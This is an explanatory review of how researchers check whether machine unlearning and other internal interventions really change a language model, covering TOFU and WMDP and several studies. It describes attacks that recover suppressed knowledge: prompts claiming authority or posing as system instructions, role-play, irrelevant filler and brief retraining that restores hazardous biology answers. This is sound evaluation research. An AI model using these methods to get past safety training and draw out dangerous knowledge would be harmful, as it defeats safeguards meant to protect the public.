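# Verifying that an internal intervention actually produced the intended change in a model

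## What counts as success when a model's insides are changed?

A large language model is a program that continues a text one piece at a time, using billions of internal numbers set by training. An intervention is a deliberate change to those numbers, or to the intermediate results computed from them, that is meant to change one particular thing about the model. Researchers may want to remove dangerous knowledge, shift the model's tone, or find out what a certain part of it does. The model usually answers differently afterwards, which is easy to observe. It is much harder to establish that the inside of the model changed as intended, because a fact can disappear from the answers and still be stored in the numbers. Researchers have several tests for whether the intended internal change occurred, but all of them sometimes give misleading results.

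### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text, and they differ with every text.

Suppose developers train a model on a short biography of Ilse Varrand, an invented author born in the Finnish port of Kotka, and someone later types "Ilse Varrand was born in". The model splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, so the vector at "in" can come to encode that the sentence is about Varrand. The second block, the MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. The units inside the MLP are called neurons, and each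 computes a single number.

A layer adds its output to the vector that reaches it and leaves the rest in place. Writing h for the vector at one token:

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. The picture goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the stream as a shared channel that the components read from and write to. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. If the training worked, the probability of "Kotka" is high.

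A model's weights contain no entry that reads "Varrand: Kotka". *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) explains that knowledge is spread over many weights and entangled with other knowledge, so a change aimed at one fact can disturb unrelated ones. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where an operator can find a record and delete it.

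### Ablation, steering and unlearning

Ablation removes the contribution of a component, or of one direction in the activations, by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. Early work ablated parts at random to learn about networks in general. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) distinguishes this from later, targeted ablation, which tests a hypothesis about what a given part does. If the model stops producing "Kotka" when a researcher zeroes a certain attention head, that head appears to help produce the answer.

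Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its activations. The activation h becomes h + αv, where v represents some property and α sets the strength. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one way to find v, which is to subtract the model's activations on negative text from its activations on positive text. Steering usually leaves the weights unchanged, and its effect lasts only while the vector is being added.

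Unlearning changes a trained model so that specified knowledge or data no longer influences it. The material to be removed is the forget set (here, Varrand's biography). The retain set is the material whose effect should stay. A model trained on the retain set alone, without the forget set, is the reference model, and it serves as the standard for real removal. Training one from scratch is usually too expensive for a large model, which is why researchers look for shortcuts. Three of them recur in the research on verification:

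- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, adjusting the weights to make "Kotka" less probable where training had made it more so. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that it soon wrecks the model, which starts to produce gibberish.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO), their remedy, treats each forget-set answer as a bad example and compares its probability with the one the original model gave it. The push fades as the answer becomes improbable, and so the model degrades far more slowly.
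- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced, trains the model so that at one chosen layer its activations on forget-set text move towards a fixed random vector, while its activations on other text stay close to what they were.

### Internal states behind "I don't know"

Suppose the developers now make the model forget Varrand. Someone asks for the birthplace, and the model answers "I don't know". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, sort the methods that go under the name of unlearning by what they are meant to achieve. Their categories, with a few additions, yield a list of quite different states that could all produce this answer:

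- The fact is gone from the weights, and the model has a general habit of admitting ignorance.
- The model still arrives at "Kotka" in its middle layers, and a trained refusal replaces it before the output.
- Prompts about Varrand take a detour. The method has taught the model to send them into the region of its activations that goes with questions it cannot answer, and the weights that link Varrand to Kotka may be intact.
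- "Kotka" has become improbable and nothing more. Gradient ascent and NPO act directly on such probabilities, and what one answer loses, others must gain. According to Shankar and colleagues, NPO can shift probability towards paraphrases, so a model that no longer produces "Kotka" might still produce "a port on the Gulf of Finland" when the question is slightly different.
- The intervention scrambles the activations on anything about Varrand. Later layers can make nothing of them, and the model falls back on a stock phrase. RMU could lead to this, although gibberish is another possible result.
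- A new association, "Varrand's birthplace is unknown", has overwritten the old one in the contexts that the developers trained on.
- A filter outside the model catches the question or the answer. The weights are exactly what they were.
- The model has lost the ability to answer questions about authors in general, or about anything.

The reference model might never answer "I don't know". Yoon and colleagues point out that a model retrained without the data may well give a plausible wrong answer because it lacks the evidence. Given a Nordic-looking name, it might guess Helsinki. A model that declines every question about Varrand can therefore be further from the standard than one that gets the answer wrong.

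### Four levels of success

What counts as success depends on how deep the change has to go. It is useful to separate four levels.

1. The usual output changes. Asked in plain words where Varrand was born, the model no longer answers "Kotka".
2. The output stays changed when someone presses the model. Testers rephrase the question, put it in Finnish, run a computer search for prompts that break down refusals, or train the model briefly on other text, and "Kotka" does not come back.
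3. The activations no longer carry the information, or the model no longer uses it. In the strong version nobody can read "Kotka" off the residual stream while the model processes Varrand's name. In the weak version a trace remains but has no effect on anything that the model does.
4. The weights match those of a model that never learned the fact.

"Match" in the last of these cannot mean identical numbers. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, and two runs on the same texts end with different weights. The definition that Yoon and colleagues adopt therefore compares probability distributions. Let Θ′ be the model that comes out of unlearning and Θ_R a model trained on the retain set only. Unlearning is exact if

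L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R),

where L stands for the distribution over all the weights that the procedure could have produced. Large models rarely if ever meet this condition. The approximate version asks only that the distance between the two distributions stay below some tolerance τ, and it allows researchers to measure the distance in behaviour instead of in weights. That concession makes the definition usable, but it also lets some of the difficulty of the first two levels back in, because behaviour always means behaviour on some chosen set of prompts. Retraining without the forget set remains the baseline either way.

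Shankar and colleagues use a coarser three-step scale: behavioural suppression, representation-level attenuation (the information is weaker inside the model but partly recoverable) and true forgetting (the model is equivalent to the retrained model). None of the methods they review reaches true forgetting. The finer scale is useful because it separates changes that nobody has tried to break from changes that have survived serious attempts, and these are very different evidence even if both concern outputs.

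A model can do very well on the first level and badly on the fourth, or the reverse. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that several unlearning methods left models with almost no accuracy on the forget set but with internal representations far from those of retrained models. On a similarity score for representations, retrained models averaged 0.80 with one another, and the unlearned models scored substantially lower. The reverse can happen when the forgotten fact also appears in the data that was kept. If an interview in the retain set mentions that Varrand was born and grew up in Kotka, the reference model will answer "Kotka", and a perfectly unlearned model should do the same. One of Bogen and colleagues' main warnings to policymakers is that removing data from a model does not guarantee what the model will output.

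### Which level each purpose needs

A research claim such as "this attention head carries the birthplace to the end of the sentence" needs the third level. A changed answer is not enough, since zeroing a head may disrupt the model in ways that have nothing to do with birthplaces. Resistance to attackers hardly matters, and the fourth level does not apply, because the claim concerns what a part does and not where the model learned it. In the terms of *From Approximation to Emergence*, the researcher has to show that the internal variable is necessary, sufficient or at least causally relevant for the behaviour on a specified range of inputs. The range has to be specified because a head that matters for "was born in" may play no part when the question is in Finnish.

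The sources disagree about what a safety measure must achieve. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, hold that filtering harmful knowledge may require only the suppression of outputs. Shankar and colleagues list hazardous knowledge among the threats for which only true forgetting is a meaningful defence. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on how much access attackers have to the model. If users can only send prompts to a company's server, the second level is enough, provided the testers tried as hard to elicit the knowledge as a determined user would. Once the weights are public, an attacker can retrain the model, edit its activations and remove any filter, so a defence that only suppresses outputs offers little protection. The second level is therefore the minimum for safety, and how much pressure its tests must apply depends on the access attackers will have.

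Under the interpretation used in most technical work, a deletion request requires the fourth level, though what the law requires is less settled. The person who asks for deletion wants the data to have no further influence. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, and then has to remove that reasoning. The model may reproduce none of those solutions and still be better at mathematics because of them. If a model retrained without the data would lack that skill, the skill has to be removed too. For memorised personal data, Shankar and colleagues require only attenuation inside the model. They ask whether an attacker could extract the data, which is a narrower question than whether the data still have any effect.

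### False passes and false fails

A test gives a false pass if it indicates that the intended internal change happened when it did not, and a false fail if it indicates that the change did not happen when it did. The model with the outside filter produces a false pass on any test that only asks where Varrand was born. A test that counts any correct answer as leftover knowledge can produce a false fail, because a properly unlearned model might guess "Kotka" by luck or because the town is a reasonable guess for a Finnish author. Testers can account for this by putting the same questions to the reference model and measuring how often it guesses right.

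False passes and false failures both occur in practice. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that current tests may overstate or understate the success of unlearning, partly because some tests teach the model the facts they are supposed to detect. Whether a verdict is an error also depends on whether it concerns the model's outputs or its weights. "The model no longer answers the question" can be a correct finding about outputs but a false pass if someone reads it as a finding about weights.

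### TOFU and WMDP

Most of this research uses two sets of questions. The first, TOFU (the Task of Fictitious Unlearning), consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune (further train) an already trained model on all 200, then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them (2, 10 or 20 authors).

The test is clean because the people in it are invented. No web page or book mentioned them before the benchmark existed, so an older model can only have learned about them in the fine-tuning, and the researchers know exactly which texts carried each fact. They can also make a reference model by repeating only the fine-tuning with the other invented authors, without the enormous first phase of training. For TOFU's main score, they measure the probability of the correct answer relative to wrong ones in both the unlearned model and the reference model, then apply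 a statistical test to see whether the two sets of values differ. Yoon and colleagues complain that several later papers dropped the reference model and counted only whether the old answers had disappeared, which turns a test of the fourth level into one of the first.

The fictional authors in TOFU are not fully independent of one another. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of the authors, and its accuracy rose on held-out questions about others. Evidently, the collection contains shared patterns that a model can use to answer questions about an author it hasn't seen.

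WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests real knowledge. Li and colleagues assembled 3,668 multiple-choice questions at a cost of more than $200,000. *ICCU* (2026) reports that 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the question writers asked about knowledge that is closely related to it or leads up to it. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent on the biology questions and from 44.0 to 28.2 per cent on cybersecurity, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 per cent.

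With WMDP, nobody can list the texts that taught the model its virology, because they are scattered through the original training data. There is no precise forget set and in practice no reference model, so Yoon and colleagues class WMDP as a measure of suppressed capability. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need. That inference is fair for an unmodified model but much weaker after an intervention meant to lower the score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that because RMU alters only three layers, it may obfuscate the knowledge more than it removes it.

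## Can questions and prompts show that knowledge is gone?

The simplest way to check an unlearned model is to ask it about the material it was meant to forget. Such behavioural tests need no access to weights or activations. The weakest repeat the benchmark's own questions, while the strongest use a second model to search for wordings that elicit the answer. How much knowledge appears to be gone depends heavily on the choice of test.

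### The benchmark's own questions

A model can score perfectly on an unlearning benchmark's original questions without having forgotten anything. Thaker, Hu and colleagues warned of this early in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024). They reviewed 72 unlearning papers from that year and found that 82 per cent judged success by one set of questions about the material to be forgotten and a separate set about everything else. The benchmarks TOFU and WMDP alone accounted for 31 per cent of the papers.

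A good score on TOFU can mean little, because a filter can achieve one without any change to the model. One such filter searched each question and answer for the full name of an author to be forgotten and, if it found one, replaced the output with a refusal. When 10 per cent of the authors were to be forgotten, it blocked 99.7 per cent of the forget-set questions and let through every correct answer on the retain set. It missed only one question, where the question and answer gave just the author's surname.

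They also joined two TOFU questions into one prompt, the first about a forgotten author and the second about a retained one. A model retrained without the forget set behaved as hoped, inventing a fluent but wrong answer about the forgotten author and naming the retained one correctly. The unlearned models tended to treat both authors alike. One that had been trained to prefer refusals declined the whole prompt. Another method, ECO, uses a classifier to detect forget-set questions and corrupts them before they reach the model. The classifier failed to detect the joint question, and the model named both authors. Both failures could occur in ordinary use, since a user could easily ask about two people at once.

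### Rewording and new formats

Testers can also ask the same question in a different format. Thaker and colleagues describe a model that had unlearned Harry Potter through sentence completions but still answered multiple-choice questions about the books accurately. But multiple-choice tests can also miss remaining knowledge. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve unlearning methods in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* and concluded that multiple-choice accuracy alone often overstates success. In an Anthropic test on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, which 新智元 described in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

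*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of rewordings. It covers eight unlearning methods and models from three families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3), and uses WMDP's biology questions. Jang and colleagues rewrote the questions as conversations and poems, translated them, removed the technical terms or replaced them with variables, and put worked examples or irrelevant filler text before the questions.

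Most methods withstood rewording. For RMU and two others, no rewording changed accuracy much, and the models kept their general abilities. TAR, which is designed to survive later tampering with the weights, and three other methods also resisted rewording, but the models treated with these four scored lower on a short test of general knowledge. Part of their resistance may therefore come from a general loss of ability rather than targeted removal.

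ELM trains a model to answer as a copy of itself would if told to play a novice in the dangerous subject. It lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the original questions from 66.5 per cent to about 30 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. When Jang and colleagues put filler text in another language before the question, accuracy rose to 57.3 per cent. That is 32.3 points above guessing, more than three quarters of the model's original 41.5-point margin. The filler contained no biology, so it cannot have taught the model the answers.

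RMU's good result, an overall score of roughly 30 per cent, needs careful interpretation because it averages some remaining knowledge with a large share of unusable output. Only about 40 per cent of RMU's answers were a single letter, as required, and about 40 per cent of those were right. Jang and colleagues scored all the others as guesses, at 25 per cent. Łucki and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, had already recovered most of the hazardous capabilities of RMU models with methods adapted to the defence, some of which went beyond prompting.

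### Indirect and multi-step questions

A reworded question still names its target. A tester can instead describe the target through other facts, so that the model has to work out what the question is about. For example, rather than asking who wrote *The Shining*, the tester can ask who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. Answering this takes two steps instead of one, because the model must first identify the book.

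Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, built such questions automatically. Before unlearning, they asked the model about a person, broke its answers into simple facts, asked about every new name that came up, and linked the results into a graph. A path through the graph gives a question with as many steps as the path has links. They then applied twelve methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with famous real people as the targets. Averaged over the methods, the results were:

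| Steps in the question | Correct before unlearning | Correct after unlearning | Share of the original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.6% | 20.1% | 20% |
| Two | 97.2% | 27.0% | 28% |
| Three | 84.1% | 33.9% | 40% |

With all twelve methods, the unlearned models answered longer questions more accurately than shorter ones, while the original model answered them less accurately. This is especially surprising because a multi-step question also depends on intermediate facts, and unlearning damaged many of these. Accuracy on facts one link away from the target fell from 98.9 to 61.7 per cent. Calling the intermediate people and things by other names raised accuracy on two-step questions by a further 2.4 percentage points. Asking the model to reason step by step made almost no difference.

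Shah and colleagues suggest that one-step and two-step questions take different routes through the model. They used Patchscopes, a technique that turns activations into readable text, to find the layer at which the model identifies each name. For a one-step question, this mostly happens in the middle layers. For a two-step question, the model identifies the book in layers 1 to 11 and the author somewhere in layers 12 to 32. If unlearning mainly disrupts the middle-layer route, the longer route could survive. This is a reasonable hypothesis, which Shah and colleagues call a candidate explanation. However, they traced the routes in the model before unlearning, so their results don't show that any unlearning method left the longer route intact. The two routes may also overlap, since layers 12 to 32 include much of the middle of the model.

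A fact can also be recoverable although the model never states it. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still holds that it has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Their test collects the related facts that an unlearned model still accepts. It puts each candidate fact to the model with the options yes, no and unknown, corrects the probabilities for overconfidence, and computes the entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is:

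H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the three options.

A fact counts as known if the model chooses yes and H is at most 1, the value for an even split between two options. A strong language model then judges how well the target e can be inferred from G, the set of facts the unlearned model knows. Unlearning succeeds to degree γ when the judge's score f(G, e) ≤ γ. Wei and colleagues found that the target could often be inferred from related facts even after the model stopped giving it in direct answers, and that even facts the model held with low confidence helped.

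An unlearned model may still know related facts from which the forgotten ones can be deduced. Whether that is a failure depends on the purpose of the unlearning. If the related facts are in the retain set, the reference model would know them too, so by that standard the unlearning has not failed. If the purpose is to keep hazardous knowledge out of reach, it is a leak, and the only remedy would be to remove more than the forget set. The test may also overstate the leak, because the judge is a stronger model and the unlearned model could not necessarily draw the same conclusions from the facts.

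### Repeated and adaptive questioning

Most benchmarks take one answer per question, and have the model pick the most probable token at every step. Deployed chatbots usually draw each token at random in proportion to its probability, so their answers vary. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how likely the forgotten information is to turn up at least once in k such answers, and found that it reliably resurfaced in models that had passed the single-answer test. The arithmetic explains why. If each answer reveals the fact with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

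1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct answer on each attempt, it has a 63 per cent chance of giving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. But a reference model that never learned Ilse Varrand's birthplace, and guesses "Kotka" 1 per cent of the time, would have the same chance of appearing to leak it. The more answers a tester draws, the more the result depends on a comparison with such a reference model.

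Adaptive tests use the model's earlier answers to improve the questions. A questioning model writes variants of a question, the unlearned model answers them, and a judge model scores how much of the forgotten fact each answer reveals. The most successful variants become the starting point for the next round. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure to raise leakage on TOFU from at most 4.75 per cent to between 8 and 60 per cent, depending on the method. However, its questioning model was given the correct answer and may sometimes have passed it on in the questions, the problem that Feng and colleagues raised.

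### The Microsoft and UMass Amherst study

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft ran several of these tests on the same set of models. They posted their paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, in August 2026, and Microsoft presented it in a blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, on 30 November 2026. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 TOFU authors and applied six unlearning methods to the fine-tuned model.

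Four of the methods change the weights. Two of these, NPO and RMU, are already familiar. The third, SimNPO, is a simplified NPO that needs no comparison with the original model, and the fourth, AltPO, penalises the old answer and rewards a plausible substitute. The other two methods change only the prompt. SPUL puts a few trained vectors in front of it, and ICUL adds examples, including a wrong answer to the question about the forgotten author.

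Forget quality is TOFU's main score, and a value near 1 means the statistical test found no difference from the reference model. The last column gives the share of answers that revealed forgotten information when Gupta and colleagues put the models under pressure. They did this only for the smallest forget set (two authors, 40 questions) and only for the methods that change the weights.

| Method | Forget quality, 1% of authors | Forget quality, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Leakage under pressure |
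|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | not tested |
| No unlearning | – | – | – | 87.5% |

Models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO or AltPO get almost the same result as the reference model on the usual score. But when tests try to draw out the removed knowledge, these models produce nearly as much of it as a model that has unlearned nothing.

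The study applied pressure with eight types of prompt, including role-play, appeals to authority, hypothetical framings, multiple choice and text for the model to complete. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. Prompts that claimed authority or posed as system instructions worked best, at 82.5 to 90 per cent, and multiple choice worked worst, at 45 to 70 per cent. RMU, which had resisted every rewording in Jang and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, leaked the most here, reaching 95 per cent on the completion prompts. The two studies do not contradict each other, because their benchmarks, models and scoring all differ, but resistance to one kind of question evidently predicts little about resistance to another.

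Gupta and colleagues do not report a leakage score from the same judge for the plain English questions. Forget quality is calculated from the probabilities of prepared answers, while leakage is judged from what the model writes, so some of the gap between the columns could come from the change of measure rather than the pressure. Even the mildest prompts, which did little more than tell the model to answer factually, produced leakage of 77.5 to 82.5 per cent.

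The more serious omission is a model that never learned about the two authors. Forget quality requires one, so it existed, but the pressure test has no result for it. The 87.5 per cent shows what full knowledge looks like under this test, and nothing shows what ignorance looks like. Let L be the leakage of the unlearned model, L₀ that of the model before unlearning and L_R that of the reference model. The share of knowledge that survived is then roughly

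(L − L_R) / (L₀ − L_R).

For NPO, L is 72.8 and L₀ is 87.5. If the reference model scored 10 per cent, about 81 per cent of the knowledge survived. If it scored 60 per cent, about 47 per cent survived, and if it scored 72.8 per cent, none did.

A model that lacks the knowledge could plausibly still get a high score. Gupta and colleagues' featured example is a SimNPO model that correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone might guess from the name. The judge is also lenient. One author checked ten of its decisions by hand and disagreed with three. In one, the model had invented an architect father and a journalist mother for an author whose parents were a florist and a game developer, and the judge scored the answer 0.739. In another, the judge scored a correct disclosure 0.190, just too low to count. Ten hand-picked cases are not enough to estimate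 an error rate, but they show that the judge can mistake fluent invention, which is what a reference model produces, for a leak.

Other answers could not have been guessed. An AltPO model stated that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, and an NPO model repeated a long sentence about another author's parents word for word, though neither prompt contained any of the answer. Some of the knowledge was plainly still in the models. The study does not establish how much, and "close to no unlearning at all" is too strong a reading of the data.

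The tests in other languages have the opposite problem, because they may undercount leaks. Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into German, French, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, without any pressure, and counted leaks in 33 of 1,116 answers, or 2.95 per cent. German had the highest rate at 10 per cent, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. This time they measured leaks with ROUGE-L, which counts words that appear in the same order in the answer and in a reference text. If the reference texts were in English, a correct answer in Arabic script would have scored close to zero. There is also no figure for the original model, which learned about these authors in English and may never have been able to discuss them in Hindi. All four methods scored exactly 10 per cent in German, 5 in Spanish and 2.5 in Chinese. A few guessable questions would also produce this pattern.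 The low leak rate is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is inaccessible in other languages.

### Why an answer counts for more than silence

The weight of a correct answer depends on how likely it would be from a model that never learned the fact:

P(answer | the fact is still stored) / P(answer | reference model).

A model without the knowledge would almost never answer "a florist and a game developer", so a single correct reply to a plain question practically settles that the knowledge remains. But it might answer "Kuwait City", or correctly give the sex of an author called Basil, almost as often as a model with the knowledge, so those replies are almost no evidence that the knowledge remains. Testers can check against the reference model, where there is one, and choose facts that nobody would guess.

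A refusal or a wrong answer is much weaker evidence about whether a model still has a fact than a correct answer is. A model that has lost the fact will fail to give it, but so will a model that has learned to withhold it, which many unlearning methods train models to do. Thaker and colleagues showed that an unlearned model can fail questions it is able to answer. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which a model unlearned with RMU answered about as well as the original model, and replaced one wrong option in each with the name of a virus that is common in the forget set. The RMU model's accuracy dropped by 28 percentage points, while the original model's generally rose.

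Asking more questions gives only limited assurance that the knowledge is gone. If a tester asks 40 questions and none produces a leak, the tester can rule out a leak rate above about 7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, provided that the 40 are a random sample of the questions that matter. ELM looked safe on biology questions until someone put irrelevant text in front of them, and no sample of the original questions would have revealed that leak.

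## What does it show when brief retraining brings knowledge back?

A tester with access to a model's weights can train the unlearned model a little further and see whether the removed knowledge returns. This is called a relearning test, or a relearning attack when the tester acts as an adversary. In the simplest version, the tester retrains the model on the forget set and counts the training steps until the facts come back. If the model regains them much faster than it would learn new ones, some trace of them presumably remained after unlearning.

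Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that there is no reliable baseline when a model is tested on the same facts it was retrained on. If the model needs 50 steps of retraining to produce the facts, they may have been hidden, or 50 steps may be enough to learn them from scratch. They avoid this problem by testing the model only on facts left out of the retraining.

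### Holding some facts back

Suppose developers assign random birth years to ten invented people, fine-tune a model on them, and then make it forget all ten. A tester retrains the model on eight of the people, leaving out Marta Quillon (born 1938) and Deniz Aybar (born 1972). The tester then asks the model when Quillon and Aybar were born, giving it four possible years for each.

Suppose a tester tries to remove ten people's birth years from a model, retrains it briefly on eight of them, and then asks for the other two in multiple-choice questions with four options each. The eight years give no clue to the other two. If the model correctly picks 1938 and 1972, it either guessed luckily or still had the information in its weights. It would guess both correctly one time in 16, so a real test needs many more people. If the tester had retrained the model on all ten, correct answers wouldn't show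 that the information had survived, because the model could have learned it during retraining.

Retraining on eight people can restore correct answers about the other two because unlearning may have taught the model a general habit, such as getting birth years wrong. Retraining on eight people can break that habit for all ten. But this test only works if the facts are independent. If one of the eight were Quillon's twin brother, the model could infer her birth year from his, even if unlearning had removed hers.

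Deeb and Roger define removal by asking what would have happened if the true answer had been different. If the information is gone, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning method, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. High accuracy on the held-out facts shows that I is above zero. Low accuracy shows only that this particular retraining did not get the information out.

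### Deeb and Roger's experiment

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and went as follows:

1. Deeb and Roger assembled four sets of facts that reveal little about one another: the years of major 20th-century events, questions from MMLU grouped by broad subject, a thinned-out WMDP, and random birthdays. To thin out WMDP, they dropped near-duplicates and questions that test a shared skill, which left 785 of 3,260. The model knew the first three sets from its original training and learned the birthdays in fine-tuning.
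2. They divided the facts into five parts of 157 questions each.
3. They made the model forget all five parts, using plain sentences.
4. They retrained it on four parts, now as multiple-choice questions, at several learning rates (sizes of training step).
5. They tested it on the fifth part and kept the best result.

They tried three unlearning methods. One was RMU. Another, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and the third trains the model on random wrong answers. The main results cover only models that lost at most 5 per cent of their accuracy on the retain set. The score is

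recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining,

with both accuracies measured on the held-out part. For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method.

The share of *knowledge* that came back is somewhat lower than the recovery rate, because guessing scores 25 per cent. If the original model scored 70 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean that the unlearned model scored 61.6 per cent after retraining. That is 36.6 points above guessing, or 81 per cent of the original 45-point margin. Even so, most of the knowledge had survived unlearning. On the historical dates, retraining restored high accuracy even when RMU had been strong enough to lower retain accuracy to 25 per cent.

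For the birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35 per cent. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2 per cent accuracy after the same retraining, so there may have been almost nothing left to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, tests on fine-tuned facts, including TOFU, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from the original training. However, they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts.

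An earlier version of the paper reported that the birthdays did come back, but its list of random names contained a few duplicates with different birth years. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared. Small flaws in the independence of the facts can evidently change the result.

They also checked whether the test detects knowledge that is certainly present. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran the unlearning only on the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83 per cent.

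### Text that contains none of the answers

Retraining can restore knowledge even when the text comes from outside the forget set. Łucki and colleagues took Zephyr-7B models that had unlearned hazardous biology and trained them on ten samples from WMDP's retain set, which covers permitted material such as general biology. The RMU model's accuracy on the biology questions rose from 29.9 to 61.6 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent before unlearning. The gain of about 400 correct answers out of 1,273 is far more than ten harmless samples could have taught. Training on five samples from the forget set instead raised accuracy to 62.4 per cent.

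NPO was more robust, rising from 29.5 to 52.7 per cent with the ten retain-set samples. Łucki and colleagues also tested a model that had only learned to refuse such questions, which rose from 27.9 to 57.0 per cent. By this measure, RMU hid the knowledge no more securely than ordinary refusal training.

This result is clearer in image classifiers because they are small enough to retrain from scratch. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers forget a set of unusual training images, such as odd-looking aeroplanes, and trained them further on only the retained images. With many of the unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten images rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. A classifier trained from scratch without those images stayed at 50 per cent after the same further training, so the retained images cannot explain the recovery.

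In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) retrained language models on harmless public text. They collected online articles related to 15 WMDP questions, had GPT write general paragraphs from them, and checked that the paragraphs answered none of the test questions. After unlearning by gradient ascent, a model's answers to 70 open-ended questions averaged 1.27 on a judge's scale from 1 to 10, and after training on the paragraphs they averaged 6.2. Some of this gain may reflect recovered fluency, since gradient ascent had left the model writing near-gibberish and the judge gave higher scores to relevant, well-formed answers.

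A toy experiment by Hu and colleagues shows more directly how the recovery might work. They trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, made it forget the lists, and retrained it on fragments that stopped at "Anthony". The model began to produce "Mark" again. When the pair had appeared seven times in each original list, it came back in every trial after 17 retraining steps. With three appearances it came back in 23 per cent of trials, and with one it never did. Unlearning had made both names improbable without breaking the link between them, so retraining on "Anthony" could also bring back "Mark".

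Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the form of the retraining sentences matters more than their subject for recovering forgotten material. An earlier comparison had favoured on-topic text but had given it more training steps, and most of its advantage vanished when they equalised the number. On TOFU, they then tried to recover the full names of forgotten authors by training one model on other questions about the same authors and another on full-name questions about different authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the on-topic questions recovered nothing, while the questions of the same form soon brought the names back.

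The likely reason is that unlearning had suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" more than the names themselves. Retraining on other authors restored the phrase, and the forgotten names came back with it. When Yoon and colleagues rephrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the phrase and the names were suppressed more evenly, and the names no longer came back. A tester using only the on-topic questions would have wrongly passed the original model.

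### Retraining compared with prompting

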